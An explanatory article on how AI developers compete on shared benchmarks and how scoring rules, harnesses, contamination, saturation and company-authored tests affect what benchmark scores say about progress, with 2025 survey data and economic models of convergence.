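# How AI Developers Compete on Prominent Benchmarks, and What It Does to the Measurement of Progress

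## What is a benchmark, and what does it mean to race for one?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare models. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, publish a table of benchmark scores with most new models. The prominent benchmarks are those that appear in many competing companies' tables at the same time. In a benchmark race, developers work to raise their scores on a prominent benchmark because their rivals also report scores on it.

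Four companies released models in the first three days of September 2026, each with its own table. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the date on its *System Card* (2026). Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) described Meta as trying to keep pace with the other three.

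The table in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* covered seven benchmarks. Fable 5.1 beat two older Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in every row where they had a score. The eleven rows in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* were more mixed. Muse Spark beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on long coding tasks but lost to it on office work. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* highlighted good results in coding, finance and law. Zeeb (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*, counted 14 rows in Google's full table, of which the new model won eight. Google's text did not mention its loss on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the model scored 19.1% and Opus 5 scored 51.8%.

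OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had the longest set of tables, with 40 rows in nine groups. Astra led in most rows, but it scored 57.2% to Fable 5.1's 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many subjects. The tables had no column for Muse Spark 1.3, which had come out a day earlier with a higher score than Astra's on the coding benchmark DeepSWE.

Five benchmarks appeared in enough of the tables to compare the four models. The scores below come from each model's own developer, with two exceptions. OpenAI published the DeepSWE score for Fable 5.1, and the Gemini scores come from Zeeb's transcription.

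| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long coding tasks, %) | 67.4 | 75.4 | 73.7 | 74.1 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer, %) | 77.9 | 66.9 | 59.0 | 72.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work, %) | 55.8 | – | 19.1 | 57.9 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows, %) | 31.4 | 49.6 | – | 41.4 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work, rating points) | 1853 | 1754 | 1545 | – |

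Anthropic has the top score in two rows, Meta in two and OpenAI in one. But the scores within a row are less comparable than they look. Marie (2026) pointed out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that the four DeepSWE scores did not come from one controlled experiment. ("Benchmaxxing" is slang for tuning a model to score well on tests, whether or not it gets better at anything else.) The problem is worse on AutomationBench, where Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. Muse Spark's apparent lead over Fable 5.1 in that row is therefore probably weak evidence that it is the better model. On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic used a revised set of tasks from August 2026, and OpenAI used a subset that works without internet access.

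### From a question to a score

A made-up question in the style of a school mathematics competition shows where such differences can enter: how many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5? The answer in the benchmark's key is 400. A program sends the model a prompt, which consists of the question and an instruction to put the final answer, as a number, on the last line. The model writes out its working and ends with "400". The program extracts the number from the last line, compares it with the key and records one point. If the model had ended with "four hundred", it might have scored zero, depending on whether the scoring rule accepts numbers written as words.

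Models often give different answers to the same question on different attempts. Suppose the program submits a question four times and gets the correct answer, 400, three times and 401 once. A rule that averages over attempts gives the model 0.75 for this question. A rule that takes the most common answer gives it 1, and so does a rule that requires only one correct attempt out of four. The benchmark score is the average of the scores on all its questions.

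Developers use different scoring rules, and the choice of rule can change a score by more than the gap between rival models. Google counted single attempts for *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*, ruled out majority voting, and averaged over several trials on the smaller benchmarks. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 88.0% in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit for unfinished tasks and 41.7% under a strict rule.

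Most of the benchmarks in the September tables give the model a task to complete rather than a question to answer. SWE-bench Verified, an older coding benchmark, consists of real bugs in open-source software that the model has to fix. According to its evaluation notes, Meta gave the first Muse Spark two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then ran the benchmark's official scripts on the model's code to check whether each fix worked, and averaged the results over 15 attempts per problem. Meta also corrected bugs in the tests for three of the problems, which shows that some failures are caused by errors in the benchmark.

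A harness is the software and settings a developer uses to run a model on a benchmark, including the prompts, tools, number of retries, memory available to the model and computing budget. A score depends on both the model and the harness, so two developers using different harnesses can get quite different scores from the same model.

Scores also include chance error. For Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Anthropic reported a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points per model. Its older model Fable 5 scored 21.4% on the public leaderboard and 24.7% in Anthropic's own run, a gap Anthropic attributed to noise. The top three DeepSWE scores in the table above are within 1.7 points of each other. DeepSWE may be less noisy, but without a stated error for each score, we can't tell whether their order reflects real differences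 between the models.

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. Some leaderboards are backed by an organisation that checks the results. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) says that for Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google took the scores on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 from the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, instead of computing them itself. ARC Prize had verified those scores on a semi-private set of puzzles.

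### From shared tests to company announcements

Shared tests are much older than language models. In 1987 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held its first benchmark for turning speech into text, and the leading AI systems failed to beat plain statistical methods. That result helped bring on an "AI winter", a long period of little interest and funding, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In 2012, a neural network with eight layers far outdid its competitors on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, and set off the boom in deep learning. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, told the magazine that they are "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they are broken but also that they drove the field forward.

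In both episodes, people could compare different methods on the same test. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes a later change, based on 231 benchmarks collected from announcements made in 2025. Claims to the "state of the art", meaning the best result anyone has reached, have moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blogs. In these announcements, a company chooses the benchmarks, runs its own model on them and decides which rivals to show, and no referee has to approve the choice.

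The choice of benchmarks also changes quickly. The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, published less than three months after the one for Fable 5.1, has 14 benchmarks. It keeps three of the earlier seven, updates OSWorld to version 2.1, and drops Terminal-Bench 4.0, GDPval-AA and CursorBench. Fable 5.1 scores 83.5% on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.1, compared with the 77.9% that Anthropic reported for it in September on version 2.0. Plotting the two scores on one line would show progress even though the model had not changed.

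### How a score loses its meaning

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, is an example. All six models in OpenAI's September table scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on it, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists 97% as the best score on record. Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.4 points on GPQA Diamond and by 14.6 points on FrontierMath Tier 4, a harder benchmark of mathematics problems.

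Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers. It can happen by accident, since developers train models on text from the internet and many benchmarks are public. A contaminated model can reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. Training on the test task is milder. The developer uses material that resembles the benchmark's tasks but does not contain the actual questions, like a student working through practice papers. Baack and colleagues make much the same distinction between developers who know what a test looks like and developers who train on its contents.

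A held-out test, whose questions the developer could not have seen or prepared for, can check for either. The benchmark-specific gain is the part of a score increase that doesn't carry over to other tests of the same ability. OpenAI tried something close to this check on Astra, which had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI acknowledged a concern that exposure to old flaws might have affected the result, so it built a second set from flaws of the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0% on it.

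Memorization may not explain the whole drop, because the new set may also be harder. OpenAI warned that some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the rules of the test, so nobody knows what a perfect score would be. A fair comparison needs a held-out test of matching difficulty, which is hard to build and hard to keep secret. As Google DeepMind (2026) explained, an outside evaluator has usually had to give the questions to the developer, unless the developer was willing to hand over the model. Google DeepMind's solution is to put the questions and the model in a sealed computing environment where neither side can read the other's material.

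The underlying principle is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for improving it. The law is a reason to be suspicious of benchmark scores, but it doesn't predict the size of the effect, which may be large on one benchmark and negligible on another.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Critics of benchmark races tend to conflate three claims: that developers direct effort at prominent benchmarks, that scores on those benchmarks overstate what the models can do, and that the measured pace of AI progress is therefore wrong.

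Evidence for the claim about effort would be what companies train on, where they spend money, and whether their work shifts when a benchmark becomes prominent. Four releases in three days show that the companies compete, but they do not show that anyone tuned a model for DeepSWE. Meta described Muse Spark 1.3 as "optimized for competitive coding performance", an aim a company could pursue with no particular benchmark in mind. OpenAI denied one kind of tuning, saying that the prompt it used on the coding benchmark FrontierCode "was not optimized for the eval".

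Scores on prominent benchmarks may accurately reflect ability even if developers aim for them. A company that wants a better DeepSWE result might train its model on thousands of varied programming problems and end up with a model that is better at programming in general. Google says that training in cybersecurity contributed to Gemini 3.8 Flash's general gains in coding and reasoning. This is plausible, though it is Google's own account and Google measured the gains with benchmarks. Testing whether a score overstates ability requires comparing the model's result on the prominent benchmark with its result on a comparable held-out test. Scores can also understate ability. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on OSWorld with its safeguards switched on, counted a zero whenever they intervened, and said that this probably lowered the score.

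The claim about pace needs evidence from at least two dates. Let A be the score a model would get on a held-out test as difficult as the prominent benchmark, and let B be its benchmark score minus A. The measured progress between two models is then the change in A plus the change in B. Suppose the best benchmark score rises from 50 to 70 in a year. If B was 10 points at both dates, ability rose from 40 to 60, and the measured pace is right although both scores are too high. If B grew from 10 to 15, the real gain was 15 points and the benchmark exaggerated it. If B shrank from 10 to 5, perhaps because developers had become more careful about contamination, the real gain was 25 points and the benchmark understated it. Saturation also tends to make a benchmark understate progress, because a model near the maximum score has little room to score higher.

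## Which benchmarks do developers report, and how does one become prominent?

Four releases in three days are a small sample. Baack and colleagues studied 11 developers over all of 2025, selecting them using rankings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers, and Stanford University's list of notable models. Seven are American or European (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). They released 139 models that year and reported at least one benchmark for 112 of them. In total, they reported 231 different benchmarks.

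The researchers went through the announcements by hand. According to the notes to their dataset, *Benchmarking-Cultures-25*, they counted a benchmark only if the developer named it and gave a score for it in a main table or figure. They left out research papers and model cards (the technical documents that accompany many releases) to study what developers advertise to the public. They treated multiple sizes of one model in the same announcement as a single release, because developers differ widely in how many sizes they publish.

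A developer that releases models often could still push its favourite benchmark up a ranking just by repeating it. To limit this, Baack and colleagues ranked benchmarks by the geometric mean of two counts:

popularity = √(number of developers reporting the benchmark × number of releases reporting it)

If two developers report one benchmark in a total of 40 releases, and eight developers report another in a total of 10, both benchmarks have a popularity of about 8.9, because √(2 × 40) and √(8 × 10) are equal. A plain count of releases would score the first benchmark four times as high as the second, although only two developers report it.

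The table below lists the ten most popular benchmarks of 2025. The last four columns give each benchmark's rank among Western developers, Chinese developers, closed models (which people can use only through a company's service) and open-weight models (which anyone can download).

| Rank | Benchmark | What it tests | West | China | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
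| 2 | GPQA Diamond | difficult science questions | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| 4 | MMLU-Pro | questions from many subjects | 7 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| 5 | AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | MMMU | college-level questions with images | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
| 7 | SWE-bench Verified | fixing bugs in real software | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 | SimpleQA | short factual questions | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
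| 9 | Humanity's Last Exam | expert-level questions | 12 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | MMLU | questions from many subjects | 14 | 8 | 35 | 6 |

AIME 2025, the 2025 edition of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, ranks first overall, although it is third in each of the four groups. The other benchmarks' rankings differ a good deal between groups. MMMU is second among Western developers and thirtieth among Chinese ones, while LiveCodeBench is first among open-weight models and fourteenth among closed ones. Developers of closed and open-weight models are therefore competing partly on different tests.

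The study covers only one year, so it can't show whether developers' choices are becoming more alike. It also covers only announcements, and the same companies may report many more benchmarks in their model cards. One author sorted the benchmarks by the ability they test, and the other two reviewed the results. Any claim about which abilities are popular to test depends on their judgement, but the popularity ranking of benchmarks doesn't.

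### A small core and a long tail

AIME 2025 appeared in 46.8% of the announcements that Baack and colleagues analysed. (Their percentages fit a total of 94 releases, presumably the number left after merging model sizes, which would make it 44 releases.) The share fell to 24.5% for the tenth most frequently reported benchmark and 16.0% for the fifteenth. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each reported by only one developer, and 89 appeared in a single release. Subtracting the benchmarks reported by one to five developers leaves about 17 that more than half of the 11 developers reported.

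These numbers are compatible with a race, because the 63.2% is a share of all benchmarks and is a poor measure of how much two companies' tables overlap. Suppose each of the 11 developers reported the same ten benchmarks and five that nobody else used. Of the 65 benchmarks in total, 55, or 85%, would each be reported by only one developer. Yet two thirds of the rows in every table would be shared.

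Some of the 146 were also very new. The dataset includes IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad mathematics problems dated 3 November 2025, which left other developers only weeks to adopt it before the year ended. The count also depends on whether versions of the same test are treated as separate benchmarks. The dataset lists HealthBench and HealthBench Hard separately, as it does three versions of BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web.

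The 46.8% probably understates how much developers converge, because the study counts AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 separately, though they are two editions of the same exam. The study also includes models that generate images, audio or video, for which a mathematics exam would be pointless. Baack and colleagues found that 74.5% of announcements reported at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

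Developers converge on a core of perhaps 15 or 20 benchmarks, rather than on a single one, and choose the rest for themselves. Baack and colleagues, who call benchmarks "narrative devices", think companies use this freedom to tell a story about their product. Part of their evidence is that developers describe even the shared tests in different ways. The creators of LiveCodeBench present it as a coding benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that included it did so. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have put it under reasoning, and xAI first filed it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

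Some explanations for the long tail are more innocent. A company that releases a translation model has good reason to report translation benchmarks that a general chatbot doesn't need. The data can't show whether a company chose a test for this kind of reason or because the score looked good, since companies decide which results to publish. Baack and colleagues think companies probably run more benchmarks than they publish. A developer might therefore work hard on a test but leave it out of the announcement because the result was poor, or report a test it made no special effort on. Reported benchmarks are useful but indirect evidence of where developers direct their effort.

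### How a new test spreads

SWE-bench Verified went from publication to general use in about a year. Its parent, SWE-bench, had the low scores that a new benchmark needs first, because a company would have nothing to announce if every model already scored 95%. Claude 2, the best model in the original experiments, solved 1.96% of the problems.

Very low scores can also mean that a test is broken, and some of the original tasks were impossible to solve. On 13 August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented a smaller set meant to be more reliable. SWE-bench describes it as 500 tasks selected with OpenAI. Human annotators checked that each problem description was clear, the tests of the solution were correct, and the task could be solved with the information given. A failure on the new set was therefore more likely to result from the model's limitations.

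The benchmark was also easy for anyone to understand, since models had to fix real faults in real software. One of the early headline results came from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. In October 2024, ten weeks after the benchmark's release, Anthropic announced that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had raised its score from 33.4% to 49.0%, above every other publicly available model, including OpenAI's o1-preview. It also published a separate post about this benchmark that described the harness it had built, down to the rule by which the model replaces text in a file.

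A week after the first announcement, Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GitHub Copilot* (2024) introduced the model to users of GitHub, a platform with more than 100 million software developers, and cited its lead on SWE-bench Verified as evidence of its quality. Any company that wanted to sell a coding model to the same people now had to compete with that score. By 2025 the benchmark was the fourth most popular among closed models. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the benchmark had become "a standard metric reported in frontier model releases", and gave contamination as a reason to stop using it.

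This sequence is consistent with pressure from rivals but doesn't prove it, since each company might have decided independently that SWE-bench Verified was the best coding test available. Companies rarely explain in an announcement why they included a particular benchmark, so the order of adoption is most of the evidence outsiders have.

Humanity's Last Exam spread even faster. The dataset dates it to 24 January 2025, and by the end of that year it was the ninth most popular benchmark overall and the sixth among closed models. Baack and colleagues rank it second in adoption among benchmarks published in 2025, behind SWE-bench Verified. But SWE-bench Verified came out in August 2024, five months earlier, so Humanity's Last Exam should probably be first. The study dates about 65 of its 231 benchmarks to 2025, and only these two reached the top fifteen.

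The name Humanity's Last Exam must have helped the benchmark become prominent. Its creators had planned to call it "Humanity's Last Stand", and they described it as the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind (each question has one definite answer). Like SWE-bench Verified, it also left a lot of room for scores to improve. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% after developers had competed on it for more than a year and a half.

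Developers kept using the exam despite doubts about its accuracy. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions and concluded that about 29% had answers that conflicted with published research. According to Baack and colleagues, more than 60% of the year's mentions of the exam in announcements came after this review. July is near the middle of the benchmark's first year, so the figure doesn't show whether the criticism slowed adoption. A developer that dropped the exam in protest would have left a gap in its results table where its rivals had a score.

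AIME became prominent in a different way, as a yearly competition for school students whose organisers supply new questions whether or not AI companies need them. The answers are whole numbers, so they are easy to score. Developers can report results on a new edition as soon as it comes out, and readers already know the exam. An old edition can stay in use after a new one appears, and AIME 2024 was still the fifth most popular benchmark in 2025.

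Organisations that track AI progress can reinforce these choices. Epoch AI began its own evaluations with GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, because they were convenient to run, not yet saturated and already in frequent use. When MATH Level 5 approached saturation, Epoch AI added a harder test based on AIME. These criteria are sensible, but selecting for frequent use favours tests that are already popular, and including them in a public tracker makes them more visible still.

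Developers also have commercial and regulatory reasons to seek high scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 publications that criticise benchmarking, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score highly on the ARC-AGI puzzles. The review also notes that the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, so a score may soon affect a company's legal obligations as well as its sales.

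### From exam questions to agent tasks

Most of the top ten benchmarks in 2025 were exams, in which the model answers questions. In an agent task, the model pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Baack and colleagues found that agent tasks became steadily more common in announcements during 2025, while tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge declined.

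The benchmarks' publication dates suggest the same shift. Of the mathematics benchmarks that developers reported in 2025, 14 were published in 2024 and eight in 2025. Of the coding benchmarks, nine were published in 2024 and seven in 2025. All 12 benchmarks of strategic planning, which test whether a model can find and carry out the intermediate steps towards a goal, were published in 2025. These numbers are small, and the boundary between the categories is unclear. Baack and colleagues class SWE-bench Verified as coding, although a model has to work through a software project with tools to do well on it. If they had classed it as an agent task, the shift would have appeared earlier and larger.

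OSWorld seems to have followed the same path as SWE-bench Verified. It was not among the fifteen most popular benchmarks of 2025, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* featured it prominently that autumn. The new model led with 61.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 had held the lead four months earlier with 42.2%. A year later, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all had scores on its successor, OSWorld 2.0.

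The September 2026 tables suggest that the shift was large in those months. All five benchmarks in the comparison of the four new models test practical work, and none was in the top fifteen of 2025. One of them, GDPval-AA v2, is a version of GDPval, which dates from October 2025. Less than a year later, it appeared in three of the four companies' results.

OpenAI's tables still included the older tests GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The change is mainly in which tests the companies report in common.

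In February 2026 OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, but seven months later the coding test that all four companies could be compared on was DeepSWE. A leading developer can help make a benchmark prominent, as Anthropic did in 2024, but apparently can't do so just by recommending it.

This comparison is rougher than the count for 2025 because it compares a year of announcements by 11 developers with three days of announcements by four American developers. Chinese developers preferred different tests in 2025, and the tests they report may have changed less or in another direction.

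### Who writes the tests

Companies also write a large share of the benchmarks they compete on. Of the people who wrote the benchmarks in the study, 43.9% worked in industry, 39.0% at universities, 10.1% at non-profit organisations and 0.4% in government. The industry share was 49.3% for benchmarks published in 2025, and 64.5% for the 2025 benchmarks that Western developers reported.

These percentages count people, so a company paper with 40 authors counts as much as 20 university papers with two authors each. Baack and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out advisers and general technical staff where a paper identified them. "Industry" also covers more than the companies competing on benchmarks, so a narrower count is more informative. For 36 of the 231 benchmarks, a developer had written all or part of the test and then reported its own model's score on it. OpenAI did this with ten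 benchmarks. Just over half of the 36 dated from 2025, so the practice seems to be growing.

A developer that writes a benchmark knows what it rewards, has seen the questions and can choose when to publish. These advantages do not guarantee that the developer will outscore its rivals. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, and within ten weeks Anthropic was using it to claim a lead over OpenAI. Companies can also pay experts to write difficult questions, which many university groups cannot afford to do.

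Epoch AI published the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced a record score on it for its o3 model, and the same day Epoch AI posted a new version of its paper that acknowledged OpenAI's support. In January 2025 critics objected that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the arrangement.

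Tamay Besiroglu, then an associate director of Epoch AI, replied that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. He conceded that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch AI was holding back a set of problems OpenAI had not seen, to check results independently.

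The dispute produced no evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems, but the critics had a point, because outsiders can't verify a verbal agreement. A hidden set would expose a model that had memorised answers, but it would be much less useful against training on the test task. A developer that has read hundreds of the problems knows what kind of mathematics to train a model on, and that training would help on the hidden problems too. OpenAI's rivals had no such access, so comparing their scores with OpenAI's was harder to justify even if everyone kept to the agreement. Epoch AI says that philanthropic grants and donations pay for most of its benchmarking, and it lists dedicated grants and commissioned work on a public transparency page.

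## Why does competition draw developers to the same benchmarks?

Among the many less prominent benchmarks, developers largely report only those that suit their own models. But outsiders can interpret a score more easily when rivals have a score on the same test, so a good result on a shared benchmark is worth more. Several groups reward such results, though the evidence is better for some groups than for others.

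### Who rewards a high score

Buyers have to choose between models that they can't easily compare themselves, and reading a benchmark table is easier. Anthropic evidently thought buyers cared about benchmark results when it cited its lead on SWE-bench Verified to GitHub's users, although this doesn't show that they did.

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) matched ratings from LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Models rated within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). That band is fairly wide, since on the usual scale for such ratings a leader should win about 70% of comparisons with a model 150 points below it. The usage share is consistent with customers rewarding high ratings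 but doesn't prove that they do, because they may also find good models without looking at any ranking.

The evidence that investors reward high benchmark scores is mostly opinion. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter argued in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* that leaderboard positions are now worth real money, especially from investors. TechTalks' *Why AI benchmarks are broken* made a similar claim about funding rounds and stock prices. Neither gave an example of an investor who paid more because of a score.

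Reiter also mentioned a journalist who told him that the media and investors want numbers that are simple to interpret. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) described the benchmark score as the number that ends up in press releases, regulatory filings and public rankings, but they didn't count how often this happens. The paper uses micro1's data on expert evaluators, and one of them is the company's chief economist, so he has some interest in evaluation being seen as important.

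Managers at AI companies respond to rivals' releases. According to TechTalks, OpenAI declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, and then released GPT-5.2. But a manager could react to a rival's product without caring about any particular benchmark. It is unclear whether researchers choose their employers partly by benchmark scores.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until he left in 2024 and started his own company, thinks benchmarks influence how developers train their models. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) describes his conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for succeeding. Sutskever thinks that "people take inspiration from the evals" when they choose those tasks. He described a developer who wants the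 scores to look great at release and asks what training could help.

Sutskever said that people do this inadvertently. He was in a position to know how such decisions are made, but he offered the account as his view of what probably happens, and he didn't name a laboratory or describe a specific case.

### Why effort moves to the measured task

Economists have studied the same pressure in ordinary jobs. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker with limited time and several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer pays a bonus for a measured task, the worker earns more by spending another hour on it, but nothing extra by spending that hour on an unmeasured task. The worker therefore moves hours to the measured task, and moves more of them when the bonus is bigger. The worker may still spend some hours on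 the unmeasured task out of interest in it.

In the standard example, a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores gives them a reason to drill the skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the employer may do better to pay a fixed salary than to reward the one thing it can measure. In a benchmark race, the reward comes from many buyers, investors and journalists instead of a single employer, and none of them can lower it on behalf of the rest.

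A hypothetical example shows what rivalry adds. Developers A and B each have a fixed amount of effort to put into their next model. Both report a score for coding but not for handling long conversations. Each can split its effort between the two abilities or concentrate on coding. Buyers have $100 million to spend and choose by coding score. If the scores are equal, each developer earns $50 million. If they differ, the developer with the higher score earns $70 million and the other earns $30 million. A developer that neglects long conversations later loses $10 million because some customers cancel. The table shows the resulting revenue in millions of dollars, with A's first.

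| | B splits its effort | B concentrates on coding |
|---|---|---|
| A splits its effort | 50, 50 | 30, 60 |
| A concentrates on coding | 60, 30 | 40, 40 |

If B splits its effort, A earns 60 by concentrating and 50 by splitting. If B concentrates, A earns 40 by concentrating and 30 by splitting. Concentrating earns A 10 more whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore concentrate and earn 40, although each would have earned 50 if both had split their effort. Neither leads on the benchmark, and customers have two models that are bad at long conversations.

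This argument assumes that cancellations cost a developer less than the $20 million it gains from a higher score. If neglecting the unreported ability cost $30 million instead, a developer that concentrated on the reported one would earn $40 million when its rival split its effort and $20 million when its rival also concentrated. Splitting would earn $10 million more in either case, so both developers would work on both abilities.

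The example also assumes that work on coding doesn't improve how a model handles long conversations. If practice on large programming projects made a model better at keeping track of a conversation, concentrating on coding would do less damage, and might do none.

### Why rivals pick the same ability

*Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) shows why developers may pick the same ability even when several are reported. In its theoretical model, users choose between AI models separately for each task. They usually pick the better one but make mistakes, especially when the two are close in quality. Each developer tries to maximise its win rate, the share of cases in which users pick its model.

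A small improvement to one of two competing models changes the most choices when the models are about equally good. If users pick a developer's model with probability p, the gain from a small improvement is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only 0.09 when p is 0.9, because most users have already made up their minds. The rival's probability is 1 − p, which gives the same product, so both developers gain the most by improving on the task where they are most evenly matched. Users would gain more if the two developers improved on different tasks.

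Donahue and Raghavan also considered a developer that enters the market with a new model. Suppose the existing model has a quality of 5 on each of two tasks, and the newcomer has 12 points of quality to distribute. If it puts 6 on each task, it wins 73% of users on both. If it puts all 12 on one task, it wins over 99% of users there and about 1% on the other, an average of 50%. Spreading the points is better for the newcomer but worse for users, who get an average quality of about 5.7 per task. They would get about 8.5 if the newcomer specialised, because they could use its model for one task and the existing model for the other.

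A weaker newcomer with only 8 points has the opposite incentive, because it wins 48% on average by specialising and 27% by spreading its points. So in this model, the strong developers have reason to build all-rounders and compete everywhere.

Donahue and Raghavan proposed a weighted win rate to encourage specialisation. It multiplies the probability of winning by the quality of the answer. Under this rule, the newcomer with 12 points would score about 12.0 by specialising and 8.8 by spreading its points. They tested the rule on data from MT-Bench-101, a benchmark that rates models from 1 to 10 on 13 conversation tasks. A newcomer with 120 points to distribute, facing the three weakest models in the data, would maximise its ordinary win rate with scores from about 6 to 10. Under the weighted rule, it would score 10 on twelve tasks and put no points into the thirteenth.

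When each task has a maximum score, specialising means abandoning one of 13 tasks, a much smaller change than the two-task example suggests. The weighted rule would also require users to rate how good an answer is, which Donahue and Raghavan acknowledge people often do inaccurately.

Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, had reached the more optimistic result that producers who use AI to create content make it more varied when competition is stronger. The two results are compatible because in the 2024 model producers have a reason to differ from their rivals, while on a shared test a developer loses nothing by resembling its rivals as long as it is slightly better.

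### Similar developers and specialists

Developers also differ in what they are good at building. Raman and colleagues included this in their model through a production function, which describes how a developer's investment turns into abilities. Two companies that spend the same amount on coding may get different results because one has better data or more experience. Each developer chooses its investments to maximise its utility:

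utility of developer i = [average over all rivals j of Σₖ wₖ σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)] − c(total investment by i)

Here θᵢₖ is developer i's level on ability k, and θⱼₖ is a rival's level on the same ability. The function σ converts the difference into a probability of winning a comparison, which is 1/2 when the two are equal and approaches 1 as the lead grows. The weights wₖ add up to 1 and determine how much each ability counts in the evaluation. The last term, c, is the cost of everything the developer invests. In words, utility is the developer's weighted win rate across abilities, averaged over its rivals, minus its costs. (This "weighted" refers to the importance of each ability, whereas Donahue and Raghavan weight by the quality of the answer.)

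An ability that no one tests has zero weight in the win rate, so investing in it costs money and adds nothing to the win rate unless it also improves something that counts. Raman and colleagues use the win rate as a simple way to describe companies that care about being better than one another. They don't assume that developers aim for first place on any particular leaderboard.

A developer in this model keeps investing in an ability until another unit of investment would add less to its win rate than it costs. All developers face the same weights, so two with the same production function are solving the same problem and can settle on the same investments. Their capability profiles, meaning their relative strengths across abilities, are then identical. Raman and colleagues proved that this outcome is an equilibrium, in which no developer can gain by changing only its own investments, if the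 returns on investment diminish strongly enough. They also proved that nearly identical production functions lead to nearly identical profiles if the equilibrium is stable.

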